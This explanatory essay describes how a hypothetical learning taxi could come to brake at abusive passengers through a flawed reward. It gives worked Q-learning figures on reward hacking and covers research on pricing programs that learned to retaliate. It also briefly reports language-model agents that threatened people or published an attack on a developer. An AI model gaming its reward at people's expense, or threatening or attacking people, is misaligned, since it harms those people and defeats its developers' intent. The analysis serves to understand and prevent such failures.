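# Self-learning autonomous systems and harmful behaviour nobody programmed

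## Self-learning systems and the vehicle that retaliates

A self-learning system is a machine or program whose behaviour changes through data and feedback, without a person writing each change. One example is the Nest thermostat, which spends a week recording how warm or cool residents keep their home and then adjusts the heating to suit them (Etzioni and Etzioni, *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). No programmer wrote a rule for that household. Driverless cars, credit-scoring programs and the software that ranks advertisements can learn in the same general way, with much more at stake.

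Self-learning saves engineers from having to foresee every situation, which would be impossible in city traffic. But a system can also learn behaviour that its developers neither wrote nor expected, and some of it may hurt people. Engineers call such behaviour emergent when it arises from learning or from interaction between systems. For example, a hypothetical driverless taxi could learn to brake sharply when a passenger abuses it, even if every part of the taxi is working as its makers built it.

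### The learning loop

While a driverless taxi is in training, its cameras and other sensors produce an observation, which might include the road ahead, the taxi's speed and a cyclist on the right. A learned rule called the policy turns that observation into an action, such as braking gently. The action changes the situation, and a program then scores the result with a number called the reward. The developers have defined the reward so that good driving should earn more than bad driving. A learning algorithm then alters the policy slightly, so that actions that tended to come before high rewards become more likely in similar situations. This loop repeats, often millions of times and often in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage.

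The policy π gives the probability π(a | o) that the system takes action a after observation o, and learning means changing those probabilities.

An inspector can find a written instruction such as "If the speed is above the limit, slow down", read it, object to it and delete it. In a modern learned policy, the probabilities usually come from a neural network, a large set of numbers (weights) that act together, and no single weight holds the speed limit. To find out how the policy treats speed limits, engineers have to run it in many situations and observe what it does. To change that behaviour, they have to change the data, the reward or the training procedure, and then check everything else again, because the same weights also govern how the taxi treats cyclists and wet roads. A learned policy also produces some action for every observation, including those nobody thought about, whereas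 a written rule does not apply outside the cases its author described. Many driving systems combine the two, with learned parts inside a frame of ordinary code.

A taxi that learns in service changes its own behaviour as it works, with no release step. Under batch updating, the developer collects data from the taxis on the road, retrains the policy, and releases a new version that stays fixed until the next one. Both methods can produce behaviour that nobody programmed, but batch updating lets someone test the new version before passengers ride in it.

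### Learning from people and learning from reward

In imitation learning, developers record what a human driver saw and did at each moment, and the algorithm adjusts the policy until its actions match the driver's. The closeness of the match takes the place of a reward. This can work with surprisingly little data. Etzioni and Etzioni mention ALVINN, an early autonomous vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, which could drive on a highway after two or three minutes of training from a human driver. It also coped with four-lane roads after training only on one- and two-lane roads. A team at the chip company NVIDIA later trained a car on 72 hours of human driving. The weakness is that the algorithm copies whatever is in the recordings. The Etzionis write that observing people will "not teach these machines what is ethical, but what is common", and they warn that cars which learn from the mass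 of drivers may speed, tailgate and engage in road rage.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstration. The system tries actions, including some that look unpromising, and the algorithm strengthens whatever leads to the largest total reward over time. Many algorithms also maintain a value function, an estimate of how much reward is still to come from a given situation. This helps a taxi learn to slow down well before a junction, even though the benefit arrives seconds later. The reward scores results, and it reflects how the taxi achieved them only if the developers thought to include that. Public argument about driverless cars has focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a vehicle that cannot avoid a crash must hit one party or another. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that design choices inside the mathematics of learning matter far more morally, and the choice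 of what to reward is surely one of them.

### The taxi

Suppose a company runs a fleet of driverless taxis. Each has a microphone and a camera in the cabin, installed so that staff could help passengers in trouble, and the policy receives these signals along with its other inputs. The company rewards completed trips and penalises damage to the vehicle. Some passengers shout at the taxi, kick the dashboard or hit the screen. One night a taxi happens to brake hard while a passenger is kicking, and the passenger, thrown against the seat belt, stops. The cabin suffers less damage than it usually does on such trips, so the reward is slightly higher. The learning algorithm then makes braking slightly more likely when the cabin signals are similar.

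After enough trips, the taxi brakes sharply whenever a passenger becomes abusive. Eventually it does this when the passenger is not wearing a seat belt or a motorcycle is close behind.

No engineer wrote this behaviour, and a search of the code would find no mention of punishment. Whether a taxi would learn it depends on how the reward weighs damage against rough braking, and on how often the algorithm gets to try it. A policy could also learn it by imitation, if the company had trained it on recordings of human taxi drivers and some of them braked hard when a passenger was rude. In either case, the policy has to receive the passenger's conduct as data, it has to be free to brake hard without a traffic reason, and something in the training has to favour doing so. A company that removed any of these conditions would prevent the taxi from learning to retaliate in this way.

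One reasonable objection is that machines cannot turn on people in this way. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos, whom Etzioni and Etzioni quote, holds that such systems vary what they do only to serve the goals people set. A robot cook may invent a new dish, but it can no more decide to murder its owner than a car can decide to fly away. This seems right as an answer to stories about rebellion, but it does not address the taxi, which never departs from its goal. The taxi can already brake, and braking raises the number that the company set the algorithm to raise. The harm arises because raising that number is not the same as doing what the company actually wanted.

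The vengeful car appeared in fiction long before engineers had to think about it. Isaac Asimov's short story "Sally", published in the magazine *Fantastic* in 1953, is set in 2057, when the only cars on the road have "positronic" brains and need no driver. A man named Jake looks after 51 retired cars on a farm. A businessman, Raymond Gellhorn, wants to take out their brains and reuse them. When Jake opposes him, Gellhorn forces Jake at gunpoint onto a bus crudely wired to obey Gellhorn's commands. The farm's cars chase and surround the bus until it opens a door and Jake tumbles out. It drives off with Gellhorn still aboard. He is found dead in a ditch the next morning, and tyre tracks show that the bus ran him over. Jake stops trusting his cars and wonders what will become of the world if cars realise that they are slaves. Asimov's plot depends on machines with vanity, loyalties and grievances,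 whereas the taxi could injure somebody with only a policy and a reward.

### Retaliation without anger

Retaliation here means conduct that makes someone worse off because of what that person did earlier. The term doesn't imply anger or intent. Engineers can test for this causal link by simulating the same trip twice, with identical road, traffic and speed, but with an abusive passenger in one run and a quiet one in the other. If the taxi reliably brakes hard only for the abusive passenger over many such pairs, the braking is retaliation. If it brakes in both runs because a child has stepped into the road, the braking is not retaliation, even if the passenger was shouting. "Abuse" refers to what the passenger does, such as kicking, hitting or screaming at the dashboard, and doesn't imply that the taxi suffers.

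Some retaliation is acceptable under this definition. A company might decide that a taxi should pull over at a safe place and end the trip after a passenger kicks the screen, which also penalises the passenger for earlier conduct. But a person chose that response, wrote it down, and can defend or withdraw it. The braking in the running example is dangerous, and nobody chose it.

The definition also lets an inquiry go ahead without first settling what machines are, because people who disagree about that can still count how often the taxi brakes, and for whom. A colleague of Etzioni and Etzioni told them that a smart machine only seems to decide anything, just as one might say that a gust of wind "decided" to divert a missile. The Etzionis treat autonomy as a matter of degree, from a hammer, which has none, to a simple satellite navigator that picks the shortest route by a fixed formula, to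 one that reroutes after news of an accident. They still regard cars as "unfeeling tools" and conclude that reprogramming a car does not wrong it.

### Why learning machines stray from their guidelines

Sociologist Amitai Etzioni and computer scientist Oren Etzioni had made the general argument a year earlier in *Keeping AI Legal* (2016). They give three reasons why such machines can depart from their programmers' instructions, and conclude that people need other programs, which they call AI Guardians, to help oversee the machines.

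One reason is autonomy, by which the Etzionis mean only that the machine makes many choices without a human involved at that moment. A driverless car picks its speed and its distance from the car ahead thousands of times on a trip. Another reason is opacity, which they illustrate with a bank that has told its supplier not to use race, or any stand-in for race such as a zip code, in a program that grants loans. The program turns down Black applicants whose credit scores are as good as those of white applicants it accepts. A court then wants to know whether the programmers disobeyed or the program picked up a stand-in from the data, and no expert can settle it by reading the program. The Etzionis attribute this partly to the program keeping no record of its steps. That is too strong as a general claim, because a developer can store every input, output and version of the weights, though it is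 hard to work out from those records why the program made a decision.

*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a shorter 2016 piece by the pair, draws on Jenna Burrell of the University of California, Berkeley, to distinguish three reasons a program can be opaque. Its owner may keep it secret, the public may lack the training to follow it, or its scale and learned parts may prevent even the people who built it from understanding it. A regulator with legal powers can overcome secrecy by demanding the files, but those powers help much less when the company's own engineers cannot interpret the system's policy.

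Learning is the reason that matters most for the taxi. Etzioni and Etzioni describe smart machines as continuing to collect data after launch and modifying their internal guidelines accordingly. Their example is a car that is instructed to obey the speed limit, observes other cars exceeding it, and starts speeding too. They infer that nobody can certify a driverless car before it goes on the road by assuming that its guidelines will stay the same. The inference is sound for a car that learns in service, but weaker for batch updating, where each version does stay the same and the open question is whether anyone tests the next one properly. The example also assumes that learning can change the car's speed limit rule. A speed cap in separate, fixed code would still apply, whatever the policy learned from traffic.

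The car that learns to speed is a possibility the Etzionis inferred rather than a documented case. *Keeping AI Legal* cites a BBC report, *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* (2014), but that report describes a decision by engineers. Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's project, had told Reuters that the cars were programmed to exceed the limit by up to 10 miles per hour because driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic could be dangerous. The Etzionis' later paper adds that a Tesla in which a passenger died in 2016 was going nine miles per hour over the limit, but it gives no evidence that the car had learned to speed. A bystander cannot tell whether a car speeds by design or has learned to, and an investigator can find out only from the development records.

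### Three meanings of "beyond the programmers' control"

When people say that a learning machine has gone beyond its programmers' control, they may mean that nobody predicted its behaviour, that nobody is watching it, or that nobody can stop it. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

Machine-learning systems ordinarily do things their developers did not predict, and this is often welcome. ALVINN, for example, succeeded on four-lane roads, which went beyond anything its trainers had shown it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that because people cannot predict what a learning machine will do, no human can fairly be held responsible for its actions. Developers should address the problem before release by testing the system in a wide range of situations, which for the taxi must include abusive passengers, and by setting fixed limits that hold when the testing has missed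 something.

A behaviour goes unwatched when nobody who could act on it notices it happening. The Etzionis' imaginary bank had relied on its loan program for three years before the plaintiffs compared the refusals with the approvals in court. Somebody at the bank could have made that comparison in the first month. Similarly, the taxi company might log every hard stop and still see only a cautious fleet until someone matches the stops to the cabin recordings. It helps to monitor for the right pattern and to give someone the authority to act on the results.

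In other cases, people can see the behaviour but cannot stop it. These cases need not involve learning. Etzioni and Etzioni report complaints that automatic emergency brakes, which engineers installed deliberately, keep a car going straight while the driver is trying to steer elsewhere. A taxi passenger may have no pedal or stop button. The company may be able to halt one taxi but have no quick way to withdraw a bad policy from the whole fleet. The remedy is an override that works in time and an earlier version of the policy that the company can restore.

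Money spent on testing, monitoring or the ability to stop the fleet does little for the other two. A taxi with an excellent stop button can keep hurting people for months if everyone mistakes its hard braking for caution. When a developer says a system is "under control", an official should therefore ask what the developer tested, who is watching now, and how long it would take to stop every vehicle in the fleet.

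## How a vehicle could learn to retaliate: a worked example

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how a driverless taxi could learn to brake in response to passengers' abuse. The company scores each trip in points, and a completed fare earns 10. When a passenger starts kicking the seats, the taxi can do one of three things.

| Action | Fare | Damage | Other costs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
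| A: drive on | 10 | −12 | none | −2 |
| B: brake sharply | 10 | −4 | −1.5 (complaints, on average) | 4.5 |
| C: pull over and call support | 10 | −2 | −9 (lost time) | −1 |

Sharp braking earns the most by a wide margin. It usually stops the kicking, so the cabin suffers 4 points of damage instead of 12. Pulling over protects the cabin even better, but the taxi then stands idle until staff have dealt with the passenger.

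The fare is the same in every row, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The company could change the other prices, which do affect it, without touching the learning algorithm. Pulling over would come out ahead if complaints cost more than 7 per braking, or if support staff answered quickly enough to bring the lost time below 3.5. Understaffing the support line therefore helps make retaliation the more profitable choice in this example.

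The table has no column for what happens to the passenger's neck or to the motorcyclist behind. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* that leaving an outcome out of a reward amounts to being indifferent to it. In their example, a car earns reward for progress towards its destination but nothing for the passenger's experience, so it may learn to accelerate and jerk in ways that passengers hate.

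### How the taxi learns to prefer braking

The taxi doesn't start with this table. The algorithm has to estimate the last column from experience, and a simple way to do so is to keep a running estimate Q for each action and correct it after every try:

Q ← Q + 0.1(r − Q)

Here r is the reward the taxi just received, and 0.1 is the step size, which sets how far each result moves the estimate. Suppose every estimate starts at zero. The first sharp braking brings a reward of 4.5, so the estimate for B moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.45. The second moves it a tenth of the remaining distance, to about 0.86. After n tries the estimate is r(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so after ten tries of each action the estimates are about −1.3 for A, 2.9 for B and −0.7 for C.

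These figures are still some way from the true averages of 4.5, −2 and −1, but they are already in the same order. The taxi needs only the order to choose, so from then on it brakes when somebody kicks.

A real driving policy makes the same basic comparison, but it is more complicated. It has no separate number for "passenger kicking", and it has to account for what happens later in the trip.

Later effects can be hard to score. Knox and colleagues doubt that surveys measure passenger experience well, because people report on themselves unreliably, and ask whether it would be better to measure whether passengers use the service again. That seems sensible for most passengers. But if the braking makes passengers who kick stop using the service permanently, the company also avoids all the damage they would have done later. A reward that counted both the lost custom and the avoided damage might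 still favour the braking.

### Why the taxi has to try braking at all

An algorithm can't learn that braking brings a reward until the taxi has braked while somebody was kicking it. Starting every estimate at zero happens to ensure that the taxi tries this. Driving on and pulling over both bring rewards below zero, so after the taxi has tried each once, braking has the highest estimate and the taxi tries it.

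A real taxi's estimates would probably not start at zero. Earlier training would have taught the taxi that braking hard on an open road is a mistake, so its estimate for B might start at −5. If C also started at −5, a taxi that always chose the action with the highest estimate would drive on every time. It would learn that driving on earns −2, but it would never learn what B and C earn.

This is why designers build in exploration, where the system sometimes takes an action other than the one that currently looks best. Suppose the algorithm picks one of the three actions at random in 3% of cases. The taxi then brakes sharply for about one kicking passenger in a hundred. Four such tries raise the estimate for B from −5 to about −1.7. That is higher than the −2 for driving on, so sharp braking becomes the normal response. This would take about 400 kicking passengers, and a large fleet that pooled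 its data could encounter that many quickly.

A company could therefore prevent much of this by switching exploration off on public roads. Some trials would still happen by accident, for example when a taxi brakes for a dog while a passenger is kicking. Under batch updating, the record of that trip goes into the next round of training along with all the others.

The company could also confine exploration to a simulator. There the taxi would learn to retaliate only if the simulated passengers kick and then stop when the taxi throws them forward. Somebody has to write the code for those passengers, so an inspector can ask to see how they behave.

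### Reward hacking

The taxi in this example is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy optimises the reward its designers implemented, even if they intended something else. One of the book's examples is a drone that is rewarded for providing coverage, so it hovers near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level.

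The same book cites Skalse and colleagues, who formally define a reward as hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward. The taxi example fits this definition. Suppose sharp braking also causes occasional injuries, and the true reward deducts 6 points for them each time the taxi brakes sharply. When the taxi switches from pulling over to braking sharply, the company's reward rises from −1 to 4.5, while the true reward falls from −1 to −1.5.

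Knox and colleagues object to the term "reward hacking" because it implies the learner is at fault when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward. They have a point, since nothing in the taxi broke, and looking for a fault in the learning algorithm will not fix the taxi's behaviour.

Smaller versions of the problem turn up in ordinary driving research. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated car that was given a small reward for staying in the rightmost lane, because otherwise it would keep switching between two safe lanes. The researchers had also tried rewarding the car for every second it kept moving, which taught it to avoid collisions but made it drive too cautiously. They could see both problems by watching the car. Retaliation would be harder to spot, because it appears only with certain passengers.

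*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 surprises from machine-learning research, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers themselves. It distinguishes systems that game a training signal from systems that break constraints the developers had assumed would hold. The taxi could do both, because its reward omits injuries and its designers assumed it would brake hard only for traffic, without building in that constraint.

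The taxi company adds everything up into a single number, which is also common. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) notes that most driving rewards in the literature combine several separate terms in this way, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) argues that this obscures trade-offs that a car on the road needs to handle separately. Sharp braking saves 8 points of damage compared with driving on, but nobody can tell from the total that those points came from throwing a passenger against a seat belt.

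Engineers can look for this kind of flaw before they train anything. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trip that contains the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculating the reward for both versions. If the worse trip scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. For the taxi, the trip with sharp braking scores 4.5 and the same trip with a roadside stop scores −1. The test takes a few minutes, but engineers must first think of the situation to test, in this case a kicking passenger.

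If the taxi has already learned to retaliate in this way, the records should show its training reward rising from one version to the next while real measures of the task got worse. Here those measures would include injuries and hard stops with no obstacle ahead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises developers to log such measures separately from the training reward. If the company raised the penalty for a complaint from 1.5 to 8 and retrained the policy with enough exploration, the braking should disappear. If it didn't, the braking would probably have another cause.

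### An injury the taxi may never learn from

The obvious repair is to include injuries in the reward. Suppose that one sharp braking in 2,000 injures somebody, and that the company subtracts a penalty P each time this happens. The average reward for B is then 4.5 − P/2,000, which falls below the −1 for pulling over once P exceeds 11,000. With a penalty of 12,000, B's average reward is −1.5, and the taxi ought to pull over.

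But the algorithm learns from what happens, and sharp braking usually injures no one. The chance that 500 sharp brakings pass without an injury is (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. When that happens, the algorithm receives exactly the rewards it would have received with no penalty, whether P is 12,000 or 12 million.

This gets worse if each taxi learns separately. If 20 taxis each brake at 500 passengers, that makes 10,000 brakings and about five injuries, and the company would probably notice a problem. Yet about 15 of the 20 taxis will never have had an injury, and their policies will still favour braking. Pooling the data would help, provided that someone connects each injury to the right trip. This can be difficult because a passenger with a stiff neck may not complain until the following week.

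One injury may not stop the behaviour permanently, either. Suppose a taxi's estimate for B has settled at 4.5. An injury with a penalty of 12,000 drops the estimate to about −1,196, and the taxi stops braking at passengers. If it still explores, it will occasionally brake at them again, usually without hurting anyone, and each uneventful try moves the estimate a tenth of the way back to 4.5. After 52 such tries the estimate is above −1 and the taxi goes back to braking at passengers regularly. The update rule gives recent results more weight than old ones, which is useful when roads and passengers change, but the effect of a rare disaster gradually fades. An algorithm that weighted all past results equally would preserve more of that effect but adapt more slowly to other changes.

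Learning from mistakes works well when the mistakes do little harm. The Brookings essay on driverless cars describes researchers at Carnegie Mellon who taught a drone to navigate by letting it crash more than 11,500 times. Nobody can teach a taxi to avoid whiplash injuries that way, because the training crashes would injure people.

A better approach is to subtract the average injury penalty every time the taxi brakes sharply, instead of waiting for an injury. At one injury in 2,000 and a penalty of 12,000, that average is 6 points. B then earns −1.5 on the first try, and the taxi learns to pull over without anyone getting hurt. The company needs another source for the injury rate, such as crash research or insurance records, and must apply the penalty only when there is no traffic reason to brake. Knox and colleagues warn that rewards should generally measure outcomes, and that penalising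 a type of manoeuvre can backfire. They mention a published reward that penalises lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Penalising all hard braking could similarly make the taxi slow to stop for a child. The company could instead use fixed code to forbid sharp braking without a traffic reason.

One way to set the size of the penalty is to price all the outcomes in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. They note that in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, the figure officials use to price small reductions in the risk of death. If the taxi's points were dollars, and one sharp braking in two million killed someone, the deaths alone would add an average cost of $5.80 to each sharp braking. That would be enough to make pulling over the better choice. An algorithm that had to learn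 this from experience would need millions of brakings and several deaths.

Designers often set such penalties much too low. Knox and colleagues examined rewards from published research on driverless cars and were able to analyse nine of them this way. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. The researchers then worked out how often a car could crash before each reward would favour leaving it parked. Even the strictest reward still favoured driving when the car crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. These were research projects from 2019 or so and earlier, one of them presented as a racing game, so the results don't show what taxi companies use today. They do suggest that competent people can write a reward without checking how much risk it allows.

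By the same check, a taxi with an injury penalty of 1,000 still scores better by braking unless braking injures more than about one passenger in 180. A manager who would never accept that injury rate in writing might still approve the penalty, because 1,000 sounds large next to a fare of 10.

Researchers keep collision penalties low because a learner that drives badly at first might otherwise be penalised so heavily that it stops moving. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that even carefully considered rewards often fail, and proposes using people's preferences to correct a hand-written reward. This could be quite effective for the taxi, since most people who compared a recording of the sharp braking with one of the roadside stop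 would prefer the stop, and nobody would have to be injured first. However, it only works if the braking is among the recordings they see.

### Copying angry drivers

A taxi could also learn to retaliate by imitating drivers who do, even without any reward for it. Without the cabin signals, it couldn't single out abusive passengers, but it could still learn to retaliate against other road users, because the outside cameras record the driver who cuts in and the hard stop that follows.

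Etzioni and Etzioni give no example of a car that learned road rage this way. They support their warning with an experiment by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, which found that most people want driverless cars to sacrifice a passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but want to be protected by their own car. That is a good reason to be wary of taking moral guidance from a crowd, but it isn't evidence about what a policy learns from driving records, because no car was trained in the experiment.

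The warning is still plausible, and a simple calculation shows what to look for. Suppose that 3% of the recorded drivers braked hard when a passenger insulted them. A policy that reproduces the range of human behaviour would brake hard after about 3% of insults. A policy that always produces the average response would brake very slightly after every insult. Unlike the reward-driven taxi, neither policy would brake hard for nearly every abusive passenger.

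The clearest trace is in the training recordings, which exist before the taxi carries its first passenger. An investigator can search them for hard stops that follow a raised voice and have no obstacle ahead. If the policy learned only by imitation, removing the recordings with such stops and retraining should change its behaviour, while changing the penalty for damage or complaints would have no effect.

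Many developers combine imitation with reward, which could make the problem worse. A policy that copies road rage 3% of the time will brake in response to three in every hundred abusive passengers, so the reward algorithm will have trials of B to learn from even if the company has switched exploration off. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* also notes that some of these hybrids give a manoeuvre a high reward when a human demonstrator performs it and a low one when the learner does, which can inflate the estimated value of whatever the demonstrators did. If some demonstrators braked in anger, the estimate for braking might start too high.

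### Bad training that spreads

A narrow lesson may also affect behaviour well outside the situations it was meant for. Researchers have seen this in language models trained on narrow sets of bad examples, but whether a driving policy would respond the same way is an open question.

Suppose the company wants to stop drivers from tailgating its taxis. It trains the policy further on a few hundred examples in which a taxi taps its brakes to make a tailgater back off. None of these examples includes a passenger. But the training changes weights that the policy also uses in other situations, and the policy might learn a broader behaviour, such as braking in response to anyone who causes trouble. The taxi might then start braking when passengers kick.

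For this to happen, the policy must use some of the same weights for events in the cabin and events on the road, and the extra training must alter them. Investigators should look at when the behaviour began, because the data would contain no examples of passengers being punished. The behaviour would appear suddenly with one update, and probably in several unrelated situations at once. For example, the taxi might also begin to crowd cyclists who shout at it. If the company restored the weights from before the update, all of this should disappear together. A company that hadn't kept those weights would find it much harder to establish the cause.

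### When passengers and taxi adapt to each other

In the calculation so far, passengers react to braking in the same way every time, but real passengers learn too. Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020), in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, argue that nobody can predict the behaviour of a driver and a learning car by studying either one alone. They describe a driver who feels well supported and starts to take more risks. The car responds with more support, which encourages the driver further, until the car has gradually taken over the driving. This is dangerous if the car then meets conditions it can't handle.

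Their evidence is mainly about the human half of the loop. In their driving studies, people sped up when the steering system helped them keep to their lane, and so lost the safety benefit. When the researchers reduced the assistance above the speed limit, drivers settled at around the limit. Their claim that the car's learning would complete the loop is a reasonable argument rather than a finding.

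The taxi could get into a similar loop. Suppose regular passengers learn to brace themselves so they can keep kicking through a sharp stop. Damage after braking rises from 4 to 10, and the reward for B falls to −1.5. Pulling over is now the better choice, and the escalation might end there. But suppose the taxi can also brake harder still, which stops even a braced passenger and results in 5 in damage and 2 in complaints, for a reward of 3. If the algorithm ever tries this, the taxi will learn to brake harder, and passengers may then find a new way to hold on. No one at the company and no passenger would have chosen the final braking force.

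This requires passengers who return, or who tell each other what to expect, and a policy that keeps changing while they do. The taxi must also be able to brake with varying force. The evidence would be a dated record in which braking gets harder, passengers behave differently, and braking then gets harder again. To detect this pattern, the company has to keep every version of the policy and match it to the passengers' behaviour at the time. A test with simulated passengers who always react in the same way would not reveal it.

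### Domingos's dinner robot

The worked example can test Pedro Domingos's objection that machines vary what they do "only in service of the goals we set them". Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them* makes much the same case. It argues that machines have no will of their own and that people give them goals, such as finding the shortest route to the airport. These programs differ from ordinary ones in being more flexible about how they reach the goal.

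This is a strong argument against the story of a machine that acquires a new goal. Etzioni and Etzioni quote the technologist Brad Templeton, who says that a robot will be truly autonomous on the day someone tells it to go to work and it goes to the beach. The taxi does not meet that standard, because it still does the work it is assigned.

The argument doesn't show that the machine is harmless, because a harmful act can be an effective way to reach the goal. Another piece in Scientific American describes a hypothetical household robot that cooks the family cat for dinner because it doesn't recognise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. This robot has the same goal as Domingos's robot cook and achieves it. His comparison with a car that can't decide to fly away doesn't show that the machine is harmless either, because a car has no wings, while a kitchen robot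 already has knives and a taxi already has brakes with which it could do harm.

A company can test which kind of problem it has by correcting the prices, retraining the taxi and checking whether it still brakes at people. The taxi in the worked example would stop, but one that had somehow acquired a goal of punishing people would go on braking even when it gained nothing by it. So Domingos is right that the people who set the goal can change it, and this matters in practice.

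His argument fits less well when the behaviour has another origin. A policy that copies angry drivers serves the goal of matching the recordings, which is only a stand-in for what the company wants. In the tailgating example, braking at passengers may serve no goal that anyone set. That behaviour still comes from training, so it isn't a rebellion, but "only in service of the goals we set them" no longer describes it accurately.

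As a defender of Domingos might insist, none of this involves a machine deciding to murder anyone. But if a very large fleet brakes at passengers 10,000 times a day, and one braking in two million is fatal, the fleet will still kill someone about every 200 days.

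## Learned retaliation and other unintended harm on record

In economics, simple pricing programs learned to answer a rival's price cut with their own, although nobody had told them to. This is the closest documented case to a driverless taxi learning to retaliate against abusive passengers by braking, of which there is no public record. Programs built on language models have since threatened people, and one published an attack on a man who had rejected its code, but it is much harder to show that they learned to do this.

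### Pricing programs that punish a price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products. In every period, the firms' programs simultaneously pick one of 15 prices each. The only past prices a program can respond to are the two from the previous period. It keeps a table with a row for each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible pairs of past prices and a column for each of the 15 prices it can charge next. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the value of charging that price after that pair. A program can therefore learn one response to a rival that held its price and another to a rival that cut it.

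The update rule is the one from the taxi example, with the future added:

Q ← Q + α(profit + δQ′ − Q)

Here Q′ is the highest estimate in the row the program reaches next. The step size α is 0.15 in the version the researchers studied most closely. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so profit 14 periods away counts about half as much as profit now. The programs choose prices at random at first, then do so less and less often, though still about 2% of the time after a million periods.

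The researchers ran 1,000 sessions. In nearly all of them, the programs eventually went 100,000 periods without either one changing its preferred price in any row. Competition in this market would bring the price to about 1.47, while a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The programs settled on prices between these two and earned, on average, 85% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made.

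High prices alone might mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period and then let both resume their learned behaviour. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54. In most cases prices returned to their starting level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the undercutting program's discounted profits by 3 to 4% and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

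This is nearly the same as the paired-trip test for the taxi, and by that standard the pricing programs retaliate. Their retaliation also depended on conditions like the taxi's. Programs with no memory of what the rival had done earned only slightly more than they would have under competition. When the researchers lowered δ to 0.35, so that the programs gave less weight to future profits, the 85% fell to 16%.

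The programs learned this behaviour by trial and error, without prompting or any way to communicate. They had effectively finished learning before the forced price cut, so a policy that stays fixed after training can still punish. A company therefore can't rule out retaliation just by switching off learning once the system is in service.

The learning took 850,000 periods on average at the middle of the range of settings, or about 97 years for a shop that changed its price once an hour. But a firm can train its program in a simulator first, as *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) did. The paper cites a finding by Calzolari and Hanspach that 27% of the companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

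A more severe punishment is possible in theory. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out conditions under which firms that use Q-learning would adopt a "grim trigger", returning permanently to the competitive price after a single cut. Calvano and colleagues never saw this in their simulations. They attribute its absence to the programs' experimentation, because one program would soon have cut its price by chance and left both stuck at the competitive price.

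### Whether the punishment deters anyone

Economists have since disputed the purpose of the price war. Epivent and Lambin found that the same programs also start one after a rival raises its price, which is hard to explain if the price war serves to enforce collusion. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs and confirmed both results. When one program was forced to undercut the other, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs. When one was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival lowered its own price in 960 pairs, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51.

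They then calculated each program's most profitable departure from its usual prices, assuming its partner's strategy stayed fixed. The single undercut in the original test loses money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had said, but the best departure raises profit by 17.5% on average. On this account, the high prices last because neither program ever tries the departure that would raise its profit.

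The return to high prices is also weaker evidence than it looked. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every possible combination of prices leads back to the same resting point or cycle, so prices would recover from any disturbance, whatever its cause. Calvano and colleagues found much the same in 92% of their sessions and interpreted it as the programs restarting their cooperation. They also noted that after a small undercut both programs drop their prices by more than the undercut itself, and argued that a system simply drifting back to rest would not do that. But such a system could do so if its path back happens to pass through low prices.

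The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile. Calvano and colleagues calculated that their programs lost at most 1.2% of profit, on average, by not responding perfectly to each other. In the newer experiment, all but one of the 1,024 pairs contained a program that could have gained by changing its behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their programs for a fixed two million periods with regular restarts, which may explain part of the difference, though they also reran their tests on five pairs trained more like those in the original study.

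Whether punishment deters abuse matters less for the taxi, because a passenger it throws against a seat belt is hurt either way. The response to price rises is more troubling, because the equivalent in a taxi would be braking at any unusual behaviour in the cabin, including singing or a seizure.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso turned learning off and matched programs from different pairs, the price increase above the competitive level shrank by 80%. Each pair had worked out an arrangement that mostly failed with other programs. This limits the comparison with a taxi fleet, which has no long-term partner and carries thousands of strangers. The fleet could learn to brake at passengers only if braking worked on passengers in general.

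### Petrol stations and language models that set prices

Evidence from real markets is more limited. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly. Most of these changes came at about the time the software became available. Because stations that buy the software may differ from their neighbours in other ways, the researchers used adoption by each brand's headquarters to help separate the software's effect from those differences.

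In a 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose only at stations with a competitor nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software. If both did, margins rose by 28%, according to their 2020 working paper. This pattern suggests that the software did more than forecast demand better, since better forecasts should have helped stations without competitors too.

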